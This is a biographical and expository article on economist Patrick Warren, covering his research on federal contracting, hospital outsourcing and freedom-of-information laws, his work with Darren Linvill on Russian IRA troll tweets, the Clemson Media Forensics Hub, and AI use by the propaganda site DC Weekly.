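# Patrick Warren, economist and disinformation researcher

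## Training, posts and research on how organizations work

Patrick L. Warren is a professor of economics at Clemson University in South Carolina and co-director of its Media Forensics Hub, a research group on online deception. He trained in the economics of organizations, the study of how firms, agencies, parties and other bodies divide work, write contracts and set incentives. Since late 2017 he has also studied influence operations, which are organized efforts to shape what a public believes or discusses while hiding who is behind them. These operations may use troll accounts, which people run under false identities to deceive others, or bots, which software runs. Some recent operations also use large language models, AI systems that produce text in response to written instructions.

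The Hub grew out of Warren's work with Darren Linvill, a communication professor at Clemson. His faculty profile, Clemson University's *Patrick Warren*, lists him as Co-Director, while his own site, *Patrick L. Warren*, gives his title as Faculty Director. The faculty profile is more recent.

Warren graduated from the South Carolina Honors College in 2001 with a degree in philosophy, mathematics and rhetoric. He served in the Peace Corps in Cameroon before graduate school. He finished a doctorate in economics at MIT in 2008 and joined Clemson the same year. He was an assistant professor in August 2012 and an associate professor by 2018, and is now a full professor. He has also held visiting posts at the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, and at Northwestern University's Kellogg School of Management, and has been an associate editor of *Public Finance Review*.

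Warren dates his choice of field to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, three years before he finished at MIT. "Why was it so terrible? That's what I was trying to understand," he said of the federal response, in an interview for Charlotte Magazine's *Clemson Profs Unveil Russian Trolls' Information War, Tweet By Tweet*. Much of his work in economics addresses some version of that question, which is why an organization can do a job badly when plenty of people want it done. An older biography, CXOTalk's *Patrick Warren*, describes him as studying companies, nonprofits, bureaucracies, political parties "and even armies".

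### Contracts and overworked officials

Federal agencies buy things through contracting officers, civil servants who plan a purchase, decide how bidders will compete, write the contract and manage it. Between the 2000 and 2010 fiscal years, federal spending on contracts rose from just over $200 billion to more than $500 billion, while the number of contracting officers rose by only 34 percent, from 26,588 to 35,707. Warren (2014), in *Contracting officer workload, incomplete contracting, and contractual terms*, asked what officers do differently when they have too much work. Warren and Huff (2012), in *Contracting Officer Workload and Contractual Terms*, had already studied the question at greater length, with a second sample from the Defense Department. Nancy Huff was then a doctoral student at Clemson.

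Nobody can write a contract that covers every eventuality, and the model starts there. Call the contract's completeness t, meaning the probability that it covers whatever actually happens. The officer's payoff is

U = v − p − w·d(t) − m

where v is the value of the purchase, p is its price, d(t) is the effort of drafting a contract of completeness t, w is the officer's workload on everything else, and m is the cost of running a competition (zero if the officer simply negotiates with one firm). Drafting gets steeply harder as t approaches 1. Workload enters in one place only, as a multiplier on drafting effort, so a busier officer stops drafting sooner and leaves more gaps.

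Gaps in a contract lead to renegotiation. A fixed-price contract gives the contractor a reason to economize, because it keeps whatever it saves, but the contract is awkward to renegotiate. A cost-plus contract, under which the agency covers the contractor's costs and adds a set margin, is easy to adjust but gives the contractor little reason to economize. The more gaps an officer expects, the better cost-plus looks. Competition also becomes less useful, because an auction selects the cheapest firm for the job as described, and another firm might have been cheaper for the job as changed. An overworked officer therefore holds fewer open competitions, signs fewer fixed-price contracts, renegotiates more and pays more.

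Warren tested this on about 150,000 contracts from 85 civilian procurement offices over 11 years. One of them is FEMA, the agency that led the federal response to Katrina. It had about 100 contracting officers, and its contracts averaged $4.2 million at signing, the second-highest figure among the larger agencies. An agency that takes on harder purchases tends both to hire more officers and to write different contracts, so simply comparing well-staffed offices with short-staffed ones would mislead. Warren instead used retirements, because federal employees retire in clusters when they reach the age and service thresholds for a full pension, regardless of what their agency is buying. His regressions compare each agency with itself across years and adjust for the number of contracts in each of 55 product and service categories. They also adjust for staff experience, since a retirement removes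 an experienced officer as well as reducing the number of staff.

A simple comparison shows almost no relation between staffing and open competition, but the relation is large when the analysis uses staffing changes caused by retirements. Warren and Huff's retirement-based estimates for civilian agencies are as follows.

| Outcome | Usual level | Change with 10% more officers | Statistically clear? |
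|---|---|---|---|
| Competition open to all qualified bidders | 43% of contracts | up about 4 points | yes |
| Competition with some bidders excluded | 15% of contracts | down about 5 points | yes |
| Firm fixed price | 85% of contracts | up about 1 point | no |
| Early termination | under 1% of contracts | down about 0.4 points | yes |
| Later changes to service contracts | 43% of service contracts | down about 2.5 points | weakly |
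| Final cost | $2.41 million on average | down 2 to 4% | no |

The retirement method gives the weakest support to the last row, which a budget office would care about most. For cost, the simple comparison does give a clear result of about the same size, and Warren relies on that agreement. Using the smallest of the estimates, Warren and Huff calculated that an average agency going from 444 officers to 488 would save about $88 million over the 11 years, and would still be about $15.5 million ahead after paying the new staff. That is a reasonable rough estimate, but the retirement estimates behind it are also compatible with no saving.

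The defense sample, 4.6 million contracts from 32 offices between 2005 and 2010, mostly shows the same pattern. Busier officers there also opened fewer contracts to competition, renegotiated more and spent more. But they used more fixed-price contracts, not fewer, which the model does not predict and which Warren and Huff called curious. Headcounts are a rougher measure in defense offices, since career military officers share the work with the civilians in the count, but that alone does not obviously reverse the result. Other economists have since studied workload. RePEc's *Patrick L. Warren*, a page in an index of economics research, lists many later studies that cite the article, including a 2021 paper by Leonardo Giuffrida and Emilio Raiteri on buyers' workload and research contracts at the US Air Force Research Lab.

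### What an organization does itself and what it buys in

If contracts always have gaps, an organization that cares how a job gets done may prefer to do the job itself. In *Cost versus Control* (2016), Christina Dalton, of Wake Forest University, and Warren studied this choice in California hospitals, where for-profit, nonprofit and public owners run the same kinds of services. They wanted to know why for-profit hospitals there paid outside firms for 25.7 percent of the cost of an average service, compared with about 19 percent at private nonprofits.

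An easy answer would be that people who manage nonprofits just care more about control. Dalton and Warren built their model so that it does not need that assumption. A manager values the money left over after fixed costs, I − F, and also values control over how staff do the work, b, with a weight ρ:

- for-profit: (I − F) + ρb
- nonprofit: v(I − F) + ρb

The nonprofit differs from the for-profit only in the function v, which flattens out as its argument grows. The owners of a for-profit hospital can take a surplus home, so an extra dollar is always worth a dollar to them. A nonprofit has to spend its surplus on things consistent with its charitable status, and the tenth million is worth less to its manager than the first. Outside contractors are cheap but hard to control. The nonprofit manager is therefore quicker to turn down the same saving for the same loss of control, even with the same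 ρ.

Under this model, nonprofits should outsource less than for-profits, and the gap should be widest in services where control matters most. The gap should also shrink when a hospital faces a large unavoidable bill, because money is then scarce for the nonprofit too. This third prediction distinguishes the model from the simpler explanation that nonprofit managers just like control more, since a bill wouldn't change that preference.

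The data cover 433 hospitals from 1996 to 2008 and 85 services, from coronary care to laundry. The cost figures exclude doctors' pay because California bars most hospitals from employing physicians directly, which leaves those hospitals no choice about whether to outsource their work. After adjusting for size, patients, county and type of service, Dalton and Warren estimated that private nonprofits outsource about 8 percent less than for-profits, hospitals run by elected health districts about 13 percent less, and city and county hospitals nearly 39 percent less. These figures are differences in logarithms, and the largest is equivalent to an ordinary difference of about 32 percent. The estimates for nonprofits and districts barely meet the loosest standard commonly used for statistical significance.

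In services that rely heavily on physicians, such as neonatal intensive care, private nonprofits outsourced about 22 percent less than for-profits. In other services, the gap was small and could have been due to chance. In services that rely heavily on other staff, such as skilled nursing and social work, public hospitals strongly tended to keep the work in-house, while private nonprofits behaved much as they did in other services. Dalton and Warren think this pattern reflects who influences managers. In their interpretation, doctors have influence at both private nonprofits and public hospitals, but at public hospitals, politicians and unions who care about jobs also do.

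Dalton and Warren used California's earthquake rules as the source of an unavoidable cost. A 1994 state law required hospitals to strengthen or replace vulnerable buildings, often at a cost of tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and the cost depended on how hard the ground under each hospital could shake. Where the expected shaking was slight, nonprofits outsourced about 21 percent less than for-profits, and the estimated gap narrowed as the expected shaking increased. The model predicts this narrowing, but none of the estimates of it in the full sample is statistically significant. It reaches the 10 percent level only for private nonprofits in physician-heavy services, so the test that would best distinguish the model from its rival is only suggestive. Dalton and Warren also acknowledge that owners choose where to operate and what to offer, perhaps partly with outsourcing in mind, and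 that adjusting for those choices can remove some of the effect being measured. They judged that leaving the adjustments out would be worse, and reported that the differences get larger with fewer of them.

Warren has also written several theoretical papers on regulation. Like contract terms and make-or-buy decisions, regulation is a standard subject of industrial economics, the study of how firms and markets work. "Regulatory fog" (2012), with Tom Wilkening, is about rules that outlive their usefulness because nobody can tell, while they are in force, whether they are still needed. With Daniel Wood, Warren modeled the politics of regulation in markets where some consumers are naive. With Ryan Bubb, he modeled the bias of regulatory agencies and the review of their decisions. Bubb and Warren's "An Equilibrium Theory of Retirement Plan Design" (2020) treats workplace savings plans as contracts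 that employers design for workers who do not always plan well.

### Measuring what officials hide

Corruption is hard to study because the people involved hide it. Researchers can count convictions, but those depend on both how much corruption occurs and how much of it is detected. In *Sunshine as disinfectant* (2014), Adriana Cordis and Warren tried to separate the two by studying US states that moved from weak to strong freedom of information laws, which let citizens and journalists request government records.

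In an invented example, officials in a state commit 100 corrupt acts a year and investigators catch 10 percent of them, leading to 10 convictions. The state then passes a strong records law. Officials grow warier and commit only 80 acts, while reporters with access to the files help raise the catch rate to 14 percent. Convictions rise slightly, to about 11 (80 × 0.14), even though corruption has fallen by a fifth. Anyone looking at convictions alone would conclude that the law did nothing, and Cordis and Warren think this is why earlier studies found so little effect.

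They used timing to separate detection from behavior. Detection can improve as soon as the files open, whereas officials take a while to change their habits. In the invented example, if the catch rate immediately doubles to 20 percent while officials still commit 100 acts, convictions jump from 10 to 20. That jump measures the improvement in detection. If officials later cut back to 80 acts, convictions drift down to 16, and that decline measures the change in behavior.

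Cordis and Warren found roughly that pattern in the real data. Conviction rates of state and local officials about doubled after the switch and then declined over time, by an amount consistent with officials committing about 20 percent fewer corrupt acts. The changes were larger where the press was more active, where the law had changed more, and where officials faced real penalties for breaking it. Conviction rates of federal officials, who are not subject to state records laws, showed no matching change, so it is unlikely that prosecutors in those states had merely begun pursuing all corruption cases more aggressively.

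The 20 percent is an inference that depends on detection staying at its new, higher level. If reporters lose interest after a few years, or officials learn to keep damaging information out of the files, convictions will also decline, and the method will count the decline as greater honesty. The comparison with federal officials does little to address this problem, because the state law never opened their files.

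Later findings are mixed. *Are Freedom of Information Laws Working?*, from the Center for International Private Enterprise, describes a 2016 study of more than 130 countries in which perceived corruption rose after a new or stronger law and then fell. The pattern is familiar, but perceptions differ from convictions and can change with news coverage. *Is Sunlight Really a Good Disinfectant?* (Global Anticorruption Blog, 2016) calls the evidence as a whole "equivocal". A law's effect also depends on the officials who answer the requests. Researchers writing in ProMarket (2026) found that rejection rates are considerably higher in states such as Louisiana and Illinois, where relatively many officials face prosecution for abuse of office, than in Utah or Washington. They note that corrupt officials may want more secrecy, but that secrecy may also make corruption easier. If corruption does lead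 to more secrecy, even in part, a strong law will have the least effect where corruption is worst.

### Other economics, and the work since 2019

Warren's remaining papers in economics are mostly about politics. In 2012 he published on political appointees in government agencies, on independent auditors and the accountability of politicians, and on whether a volunteer army changes public support for war. He wrote a 2013 article with Per Fredriksson and Le Wang on governors, parties and economic policy. "Firearms and Lynching" (2023), written with Michael Makowsky, applies economic methods to the history of racial violence in the United States.

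Since 2019, his publications have mainly been about disinformation, but he has continued to work in economics. His EconPapers page lists a 2025 working paper, written with J. L. García and L. R. Watson, on basic income, employment and skills in a poor, non-urban area. His Clemson profile also lists a field experiment on discrimination in college admissions and another paper with Wilkening, on how teams manage shared understandings.

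## The Russian troll archive and the founding of the Media Forensics Hub

Warren's work on disinformation began over the winter break of 2017, while he and Linvill were playing the board game Pandemic. During breaks, they talked about a list of Twitter accounts that Democrats on the House Intelligence Committee had released that November. The list named 2,752 accounts that Twitter attributed to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), a St. Petersburg company whose staff ran false American accounts on social media for Russian state purposes. Linvill told Charlotte Magazine that he had expected nothing to come of their conversation.

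### Recovering the tweets

Twitter had suspended the accounts and removed their tweets, only a small fraction of which were in public web archives. But Clemson's Social Media Listening Center had Social Studio, a program that companies use to follow what people say about them online. Social Studio copied tweets almost as soon as they appeared and kept the copies after Twitter removed the originals.

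Retrieving the copies was difficult because searching by account name was unreliable once Twitter had suspended an account. Linvill and Warren describe a workaround in their 2018 working paper, *Troll Factories*. A keyword search for "tweet from" followed by the account's name returned everything the account had posted, along with tweets from unrelated users with similar names. A search for the IRA's @Brooooke, for instance, returned tweets from ten other users with variations on that name. Linvill and Warren removed 17,980 such tweets.

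Linvill and Warren then filtered the committee's updated list of June 2018, which had 3,841 accounts. Of these, 1,034 had posted nothing between June 19, 2015, the earliest date they could search, and the end of 2017. Another 1,472 tweeted mainly in languages other than English, most often Russian, and they set aside those accounts' 828,219 tweets to concentrate on the American operation. They also dropped 24 accounts that did not seem to be doing the IRA's political work: six advertised products and services such as diets, payday loans and essay writing, and 18 appeared to belong to ordinary people. That left 1,311 accounts and 1,875,029 tweets.

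The archive depends on Twitter's judgment about who was a Russian troll, as those 24 accounts show. An earlier version of the list included at least four real people, whom Linvill and Warren helped journalists find and interview. The 24 removed accounts were under 1 percent of the total but had produced about 5 percent of the tweets.

The public version of the archive is larger than the working paper's because it includes foreign-language tweets and covers a longer period. FiveThirtyEight, a news site known for statistical reporting, published nearly 3 million of the tweets in 2018. According to New, in *Compiling Russian Troll Tweets*, they came from 2,848 accounts and ran from February 2012 to May 2018. Adding just the foreign-language tweets to the working paper's total gives about 2.7 million.

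### Five types of account

Linvill did most of the reading. He and Warren sorted the accounts into five categories, which they developed as they examined each account's name, hashtags, links and the causes it promoted.

| Type | Accounts | Tweets | Tweets per account | What the accounts posted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right Troll | 617 | 663,740 | 1,076 | Nativist and populist messages, support for Trump |
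| Left Troll | 230 | 405,549 | 1,763 | Messages about race and other identities, often in the style of Black Lives Matter |
| News Feed | 54 | 567,846 | 10,516 | Mostly real local news, under names such as @OnlineMemphis |
| Hashtag Gamer | 110 | 216,895 | 1,955 | Jokes in Twitter word games, some of them political |
| Fearmonger | 122 | 10,161 | 83 | An invented food-poisoning scare at Thanksgiving 2015 |

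Another 178 accounts had tweeted too little to classify.

To check the categories, the two men separately sorted the same 50 accounts and compared results using Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement that allows for lucky matches:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

The two coders scored 0.92 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. They disagreed only 8 percent as often as chance would predict, and only over accounts with very few tweets. But they had also invented the categories together, so the high score is better evidence that they applied their own definitions consistently than that an outsider would have divided the accounts the same way, or that the IRA did.

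Both kinds of political troll attacked the center of their own side. Right Trolls attacked mainstream Republicans and seldom mentioned taxes, abortion or regulation. Left Trolls praised Bernie Sanders before the election and attacked Hillary Clinton. In an interview for the Technology Policy Institute's *How Russian Twitter Trolls Influence Society and Elections with Patrick Warren* (2018), Warren said the aim was to make the left and the right each look more extreme than they were, and that the trolls told few outright lies.

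Unlike the other IRA accounts, the Fearmongers invented a story. They claimed that turkeys from Koch Foods, a real poultry company, had given Walmart customers salmonella, and some of them blamed the Koch brothers, who have no connection to the company. Nobody picked up the story. Warren thinks the IRA learned from this that pushing other people's stories was easier than inventing its own.

The News Feeds puzzled him more, since most of them just repeated legitimate local headlines. In a preliminary comparison with their sources, the word "shooting" appeared in about 1.5 percent of the original headlines and roughly 3 percent of those the trolls chose. That bias might make a city seem more dangerous than it is. Warren was unsure whether to call the difference big, since the rate doubled but rose by only about 1.5 percentage points.

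### The IRA as a factory

By 2015 the IRA had roughly 1,000 employees. Warren had staffing records and contracts for federal procurement offices but not for the IRA, so he and Linvill had to infer how it was organized from what it produced.

They concluded that the IRA worked like a factory with interchangeable parts. Accounts of the same type were good substitutes for each other, so if Twitter banned one Right Troll, the staff could carry on with another. But a Right Troll was a poor substitute for a Hashtag Gamer. The IRA's managers therefore had to decide how many hours of labor to give each type, and they could change the mix when circumstances changed.

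The daily figures are consistent with this. News Feeds together averaged about 613 tweets a day, with a standard deviation of 380. Right Trolls averaged 716, but their output varied far more, with a standard deviation of 1,347. On the day of the final presidential debate in October 2016, Hashtag Gamers were busy joking under #RejectedDebateTopics, while the other types did very little. Right Trolls surged the day after a bombing in New York's Chelsea neighborhood that September.

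During some shifts, operators seem to have worked on one type of account at a time. On September 12, 2016, they began with Hashtag Gamers and moved on to Right Trolls, and two days later they reversed the order. Warren said that the same person might run accounts of every type. If so, the accounts were more specialized than the workers, which differs a little from the textbook assembly line, where each worker repeats one task.

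This description of the output is persuasive, but the formal test behind it is modest. Linvill and Warren used a Kruskal–Wallis test, which checks whether several sets of numbers could plausibly have come from the same distribution. They found this implausible, both for the whole period and for each of the three stretches they examined closely. That establishes that the types behaved differently, but not why. Linvill and Warren wrote that without knowing the IRA's goals, they could only speculate about its strategy.

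Warren and Linvill (2019) presented a version of the argument, *Troll Factories*, in a session on autocracies at the Society for Institutional and Organizational Economics conference in Stockholm. The paper used data from September 2009 to June 2018. Warren has served on the society's board.

### What happened on October 6, 2016

The IRA's busiest day in the archive was October 6, 2016. Starting at about 8 a.m. New York time, Left Trolls and, to a lesser extent, Right Trolls tweeted heavily for at least 14 hours. Their activity surged again early on October 7. At about 4:30 that afternoon, WikiLeaks released the first emails stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Clinton's campaign.

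Warren believes the IRA knew the emails would be released. The trolls could not mention them in advance without revealing that knowledge, but they retweeted and tagged Sanders supporters who already distrusted Clinton. These people were likely to react angrily to the emails, and Warren thinks the IRA wanted them active and prominent when the news broke.

This is an inference from the timing and from the choice of people to retweet. US prosecutors attributed the theft of the emails to the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, which is separate from the IRA. For Warren's account to be right, the trolls would have had to learn of the release, and nothing in the tweets shows how they did. Later work by the same two researchers also found that October 6 began a new pattern of activity that lasted until May 2017, which makes the date look less special. An operation planning a big push for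 the last month of the campaign might well have started it that week anyway.

### How the trolls used real people

In 2020, Linvill and Warren published *Engaging with others* in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review*. They studied how the trolls dealt with people outside the IRA and found that Left and Right Trolls went through three phases.

A new troll began by replying to prominent accounts in the community it wanted to join. Replies to accounts outside the IRA made up about 15 percent of an average troll's early output and fell below 5 percent over its first 1,000 tweets. The troll then built a reputation and a following by posting roughly equal amounts of its own material and retweets of outside accounts. Finally, in September and October 2016, it almost stopped writing its own tweets, and over 90 percent of Left and Right Troll output was retweets of outside accounts.

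The early phase seems to have depended on the age of the accounts rather than the election calendar. The IRA introduced a second batch of Right Trolls in 2016, and Right Trolls as a group then went through a second period of replying to outsiders that summer, long after the Left Trolls had finished theirs. The evidence is weaker for the last phase, because both sides switched to it within a few weeks of each other, just before the election.

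Between October 2016 and May 2017, the trolls amplified more than 100,000 outside accounts. Most shared the politics the troll was pretending to have. They had fewer followers, and were less often verified by Twitter, than the accounts ordinary users retweeted when discussing Trump or Clinton in October 2016. Linvill and Warren infer that the IRA was trying to make sympathetic but obscure people more prominent. However, the follower counts date from January 2019, more than two years after many of the retweets, and 13 percent of the accounts the trolls had retweeted were gone by then.

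The IRA's last phase has a parallel in Warren's hospital research, although *Engaging with others* does not draw it. In that phase, the IRA got most of its words from outside by retweeting real Americans. The words were free, but the IRA could only choose whom to retweet and had no control over what those people would say next.

### Did any of it work?

In 2018, the Technology Policy Institute asked Warren whether the campaign had achieved its aims. He replied, "We have no such evidence," and explained why he could not answer what he called the million-dollar question.

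An economist would normally estimate the trolls' effect by comparing how people's behavior changed after contact with them to how it changed among similar people who had no contact. But it is hard to be sure that anyone on Twitter had no contact. A user who never saw a troll's tweet may have argued with someone who had, or joined a conversation that trolls had helped to start. If the comparison group has also been affected, the method will understate the effect and may miss it.

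Warren offered some indirect evidence of the campaign's effect. The IRA tweeted more in the year after the election than in the year before, and its accounts gained followers faster, so its managers presumably thought the work was effective. They may have been right, but an organization can also grow because its sponsors reward activity they can count, whether or not it changes anyone's mind. Warren has spent much of his career studying failures of that sort.

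Gregory Eady and colleagues later made the best-known attempt to measure the effect directly, in *Nature Communications* (2023). They combined repeated surveys of American Twitter users with records of the posts those users could have seen during the 2016 campaign. One percent of the users accounted for 70 percent of the exposure to IRA accounts, and exposure was concentrated among strong Republicans, few of whom needed persuading to vote for Trump. Eady and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between exposure and changes in attitudes, polarization or voting.

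This is strong evidence against the simple story that voters read Russian tweets and changed their minds. It bears less on Warren's own hypothesis, which he called "second order agenda setting". He thought the trolls' words mattered little. People tweet more when others respond to them, so trolls could make the angriest people on each side more active by liking and retweeting them, and everyone else would then see a more extreme conversation. This could affect a survey respondent who never saw an IRA account, and Eady's measure would count that person as unexposed.

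Warren also described how to test the idea. Researchers would take perhaps the thousand outsiders whom the trolls retweeted or mentioned most, match each with a similar user whom the trolls had ignored, and see whether the first group became more active. They would also have to check that the trolls had picked people whose activity would make each side look more extreme. *Engaging with others* partly addresses the second question by describing whom the trolls chose, but it does not measure whether those people tweeted more afterward. The hypothesis therefore remains plausible but unproven, and the direct studies' inability to rule it out should not count in its favor.

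### The Hub, its users and its money

Politicians and officials took an interest in the research before the question of the trolls' effects was settled. In September 2018, Senator Susan Collins told Twitter's chief executive, Jack Dorsey, that she had learned from Clemson, not Twitter, that Russian trolls had targeted her. According to Clemson News' *National security agencies tap Clemson professors' Russian trolling research*, the Senate Intelligence Committee had called the researchers at 10 o'clock one night that month about a briefing the next day. They also shared their work with the Department of Homeland Security and spoke to about 150 members of Army Cyber Command, which defends the Army's networks, after the Army heard about them on the radio. Warren told Clemson News that the IRA's work was "essentially a guerrilla marketing campaign", not espionage.

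The two men had meanwhile begun looking for trolls that Twitter had not yet caught. By October 2018, they were following around 20 accounts that they strongly believed belonged to the IRA. Some of these published the address and phone number of a New York woman who had falsely accused a nine-year-old boy of assault, which Warren took as an attempt to encourage violence. He acknowledged that they could not prove who ran such accounts, because only the platforms and governments had the necessary internet traffic records.

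The research had been, by Warren's account, a two-man operation with little money until the Media Forensics Hub gave it a permanent home at Clemson's Watt Family Innovation Center in May 2020. A four-year grant through the South Carolina Research Authority, described in Clemson News' *Troll Spotting*, paid for the launch. The Hub was to store data, offer the public tools such as its Spot the Troll quiz, and bring together researchers from Clemson and elsewhere.

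The Hub received much more money in 2022, when the Knight Foundation, which supports journalism and media research, gave it $3.8 million. Clemson matched the grant, for a total of $7.6 million over four years. The Hub planned to hire four more faculty members, in psychology, communication, marketing and computer science. In Clemson News' *Clemson Media Forensics Hub receives $3.8 million grant*, Warren said that the Hub's mix of disciplines had been "accidental" at first, because he and Linvill happened to come from different departments. With the new positions, they could choose which disciplines to add. The Hub also took part in a $5 million National Science Foundation project to protect older adults from online scams. Five universities shared that money, and the University at Buffalo led the project.

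In 2025, federal support for this kind of research shrank abruptly. The New York Times' *Trump Administration Cancels Scores of Grants* (2025) reported cancellations across the study of misinformation. None of the grant abstracts its reporters reviewed called for censoring content. The Hub had federal money too, including a Justice Department grant of about $953,000. In The College Fix's *DOJ funds $953k university project*, Mike Davis of the Internet Accountability Project called such government involvement "plainly unconstitutional". But the Hub's largest known grant came from a private foundation, and its university matched it, so the Hub was probably less exposed to the cuts than groups that relied on federal money. The scam project was a two-year agreement from 2022, so it would have been due to end before the cancellations began.

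The Hub's four years of Knight funding end in 2026, which is its more immediate financial problem. Kindora's *John S. and James L. Knight Foundation*, a grants directory entry, lists a $1,261,925 payment to the Hub under 2025. That is almost exactly a third of $3.8 million, so it looks more like an installment of the 2022 grant than a new one. Clemson University's *Funding and Partnerships* names only Knight and the South Carolina Research Authority as the Hub's backers.

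Clemson University's Media Forensics Hub lists among its alumni Ayse Lokmanoglu, now at Boston University; Gina Cui, now at Coastal Carolina University; and Morgan Wack, now at the University of Zurich. The Hub has kept recruiting and has nine faculty and postdoctoral researchers besides its two directors. One of the nine, Mengqi Zhang, finished a doctorate in economics in 2025 and studies information as a product that people will pay for.

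The newest award, a $200,000 fellowship from the Carnegie Corporation of New York, went to Linvill personally in May 2026. According to Clemson News' *Linvill named Andrew Carnegie Fellow* (2026), it will support his work with the Hub on foreign influence and how AI is changing it. He plans to write a book.

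## What AI changed in state influence operations

In October 2023, a Nigerian news site falsely reported that Olena Zelenska, the wife of Ukraine's president, had spent a million dollars on Cartier jewelry and gotten a sales employee fired. Linvill and Warren traced the story to a Russian campaign that researchers now call Storm-1516, and found that one of the websites spreading it had begun to use AI.

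### How to launder a story

The Cartier story started as a YouTube video on a new account with no followers, in which a supposed former intern held up a receipt. Someone then paid West African news sites to run the story. DC Weekly, a fake American news site, repeated it for American readers, and influencers, some of them perhaps paid, helped it reach tens of thousands of people on social media. Linvill gave this account in CXOTalk's *How AI-Driven Disinformation Works (and How to Stop It)*, a June 2024 interview with him and Warren. He added that Italian journalists had identified the actress as likely a beautician in St. Petersburg.

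Linvill and Warren call this narrative laundering, which means passing a planted story through a chain of outlets until it looks like news and its origin is hidden. The method is old, as Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’* explains. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union used a letter in an Indian newspaper to blame the United States for the AIDS virus. Warren told CXOTalk that technology had cut the time a story takes to reach public discussion from years to weeks, and had let this campaign run 38 stories in six months.

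DC Weekly helped launder more than a dozen such stories, including one, repeated by members of Congress, which claimed that President Zelenskyy had bought luxury yachts. A site that published only lies about Ukraine would have looked odd, so its operators also published a constant supply of other outlets' news under the names of invented journalists. The evidence of AI use concerns this filler, while people seem to have produced the planted stories.

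### DC Weekly before and after the switch

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett, Linvill and Warren, 2025) used DC Weekly to study what happens when a working propaganda outlet adopts AI. The team downloaded nearly all of the site's posts before the BBC and the Hub exposed it in December 2023. They analyzed the 22,889 articles it published from April through November 2023, an average of about 94 a day.

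Until September 20, DC Weekly copied its filler articles word for word, mostly from The Gateway Pundit, a right-wing American site, and RT, the Russian state broadcaster. From that date, the articles had new wording, but their facts, quotations and pictures often matched stories that Fox News or Russian state media had published the same day. One September 20 article included a note that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

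After the switch, DC Weekly published 2.4 times as many articles a day as in the busier part of the earlier period. Wack and colleagues also ran a regression discontinuity analysis, which fits a trend on each side of a date and measures the jump between them. They found a significant increase, but the site had cut back sharply in the two months before the switch. A lull like that can easily exaggerate the jump, so the 2.4 figure is safer.

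Why AI raised output is less obvious, since copying and pasting already took almost no effort. It probably gave the operators more to copy. Previously they needed articles that already had the right slant, and only a few hyperpartisan sites supplied them. With a language model, they could add the slant to an ordinary news report or translate a Russian one. Some articles accidentally included parts of the operators' instructions, known as prompt leaks. In one, the operators asked for a tone critical of American support for the war in Ukraine. Other leaks show that the model also scored articles for importance, presumably to help choose which ones to run, and gave a 75 to a Fox News story about alleged abuses at the tax agency.

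Wack and colleagues say they cannot rule out that the operators changed other things that September. New staff or a new budget arriving along with the software could also explain the lull followed by a burst of activity.

### Did the site cover more?

To measure the range of topics, the team used a statistical model that sorts words into topics, 28 in this case, and estimates what share of each article belongs to each topic. They then calculated each article's entropy:

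H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the article that belongs to topic i. An article entirely about one topic scores 0. With natural logarithms, an article that is 91 percent about one topic and 9 percent about another scores 0.30, and a split of 83 and 17 percent scores 0.46. The average for DC Weekly rose from 0.29 before the switch to 0.45 after it. Wack and colleagues call this almost double, but it is a rise of about 55 percent. The direction held for every number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48.

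This is not an ideal measure of a site's breadth, because it averages the mix of topics within each article. A newspaper with one article on football, one on taxes and one on Ukraine would score close to 0 if each article kept to its subject. The wider set of sources is better evidence that DC Weekly broadened its coverage.

The team also used a second language model to rate, from 0 to 1, how strongly each article's text supported a simple statement, and compared the ratings for June and October.

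| Statement | June 2023 | October 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| The text mentions guns | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| The text mentions crime | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| This is US domestic news | 0.57 | 0.39 |
| This is international news | 0.70 | 0.83 |

War reporting after Hamas attacked Israel on October 7 could have produced the increase in coverage of guns and crime, but the increase remained sizeable after the team adjusted for how much each article discussed Israel and Ukraine. The team acknowledges that the shift may have been accidental. If Fox News runs more crime stories than The Gateway Pundit and RT do, the change of source would be enough to cause it.

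### Did the articles still persuade?

Publishing more articles would help a propagandist less if readers found them less persuasive or credible, so the team ran a survey experiment. They randomly chose ten articles about the war in Ukraine from before the switch and ten from after it. Through the survey company Prolific, they recruited 892 American adults, balanced by age, gender and party. They excluded eight who finished in under 90 seconds and four who failed an attention check, leaving 880. Each participant read an article from one of the two periods, then rated their agreement with its main claim and the website's credibility from 1 to 5.

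Articles from both periods substantially raised agreement above baseline. The older, copied articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant. Ratings of the site's credibility, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, differed by 0.012 (p = 0.513), which implies that the true difference is unlikely to exceed about 0.05 in either direction. AI did not make people less willing to share the articles either.

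The experiment is a good test of the rewriting, at least for a 2023 model and one topic. It is weaker evidence of DC Weekly's effect on the public, because participants had agreed to read an article and answered questions right afterward.

Persuasion may also be the wrong thing to measure. Warren, Linvill and others have since published a paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* on how far laundered stories changed what people talked about. Warren and Linvill discussed it with Dean Jackson, a contributing editor at Tech Policy Press, in Jackson and Hendrix's *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work* (2026). The paper follows 11 invented stories about Zelenskyy's supposed extravagance, each with a distinctive word. For instance, almost nobody on X had mentioned Zelenskyy and yachts together before the yacht story appeared, so the researchers could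 compare the share of all posts naming Zelenskyy that also included "yacht" before and after. They needed only the counts, which are much easier to get from X than the posts themselves, though they also read a large sample as a check. According to Linvill, a planted story accounted on average for about 8 percent of the conversation about Zelenskyy in the week after it appeared.

That is a large share for a made-up story, and it fits Warren's earlier idea that trolls matter because they change the conversation. But a keyword count includes people who mentioned the yachts to mock or debunk the story. The 11 stories were also well documented, which is less likely for a story that nobody noticed. The 8 percent measures the effect of laundering as a whole, so it cannot be credited to AI.

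### Promoting and demoting

Warren told CXOTalk that there was "too much attention on accounts in general". He prefers to start from what he calls objects of influence, meaning the accounts, websites, hashtags or stories that an operation wants to make more or less prominent. How the operation does this is then a tactical choice that depends on its goal, its abilities and the available technology. Warren (2025) used this framework in a talk at the conference of PASCAL, a consortium of South Carolina's academic libraries, to discuss how AI had affected different operators' techniques.

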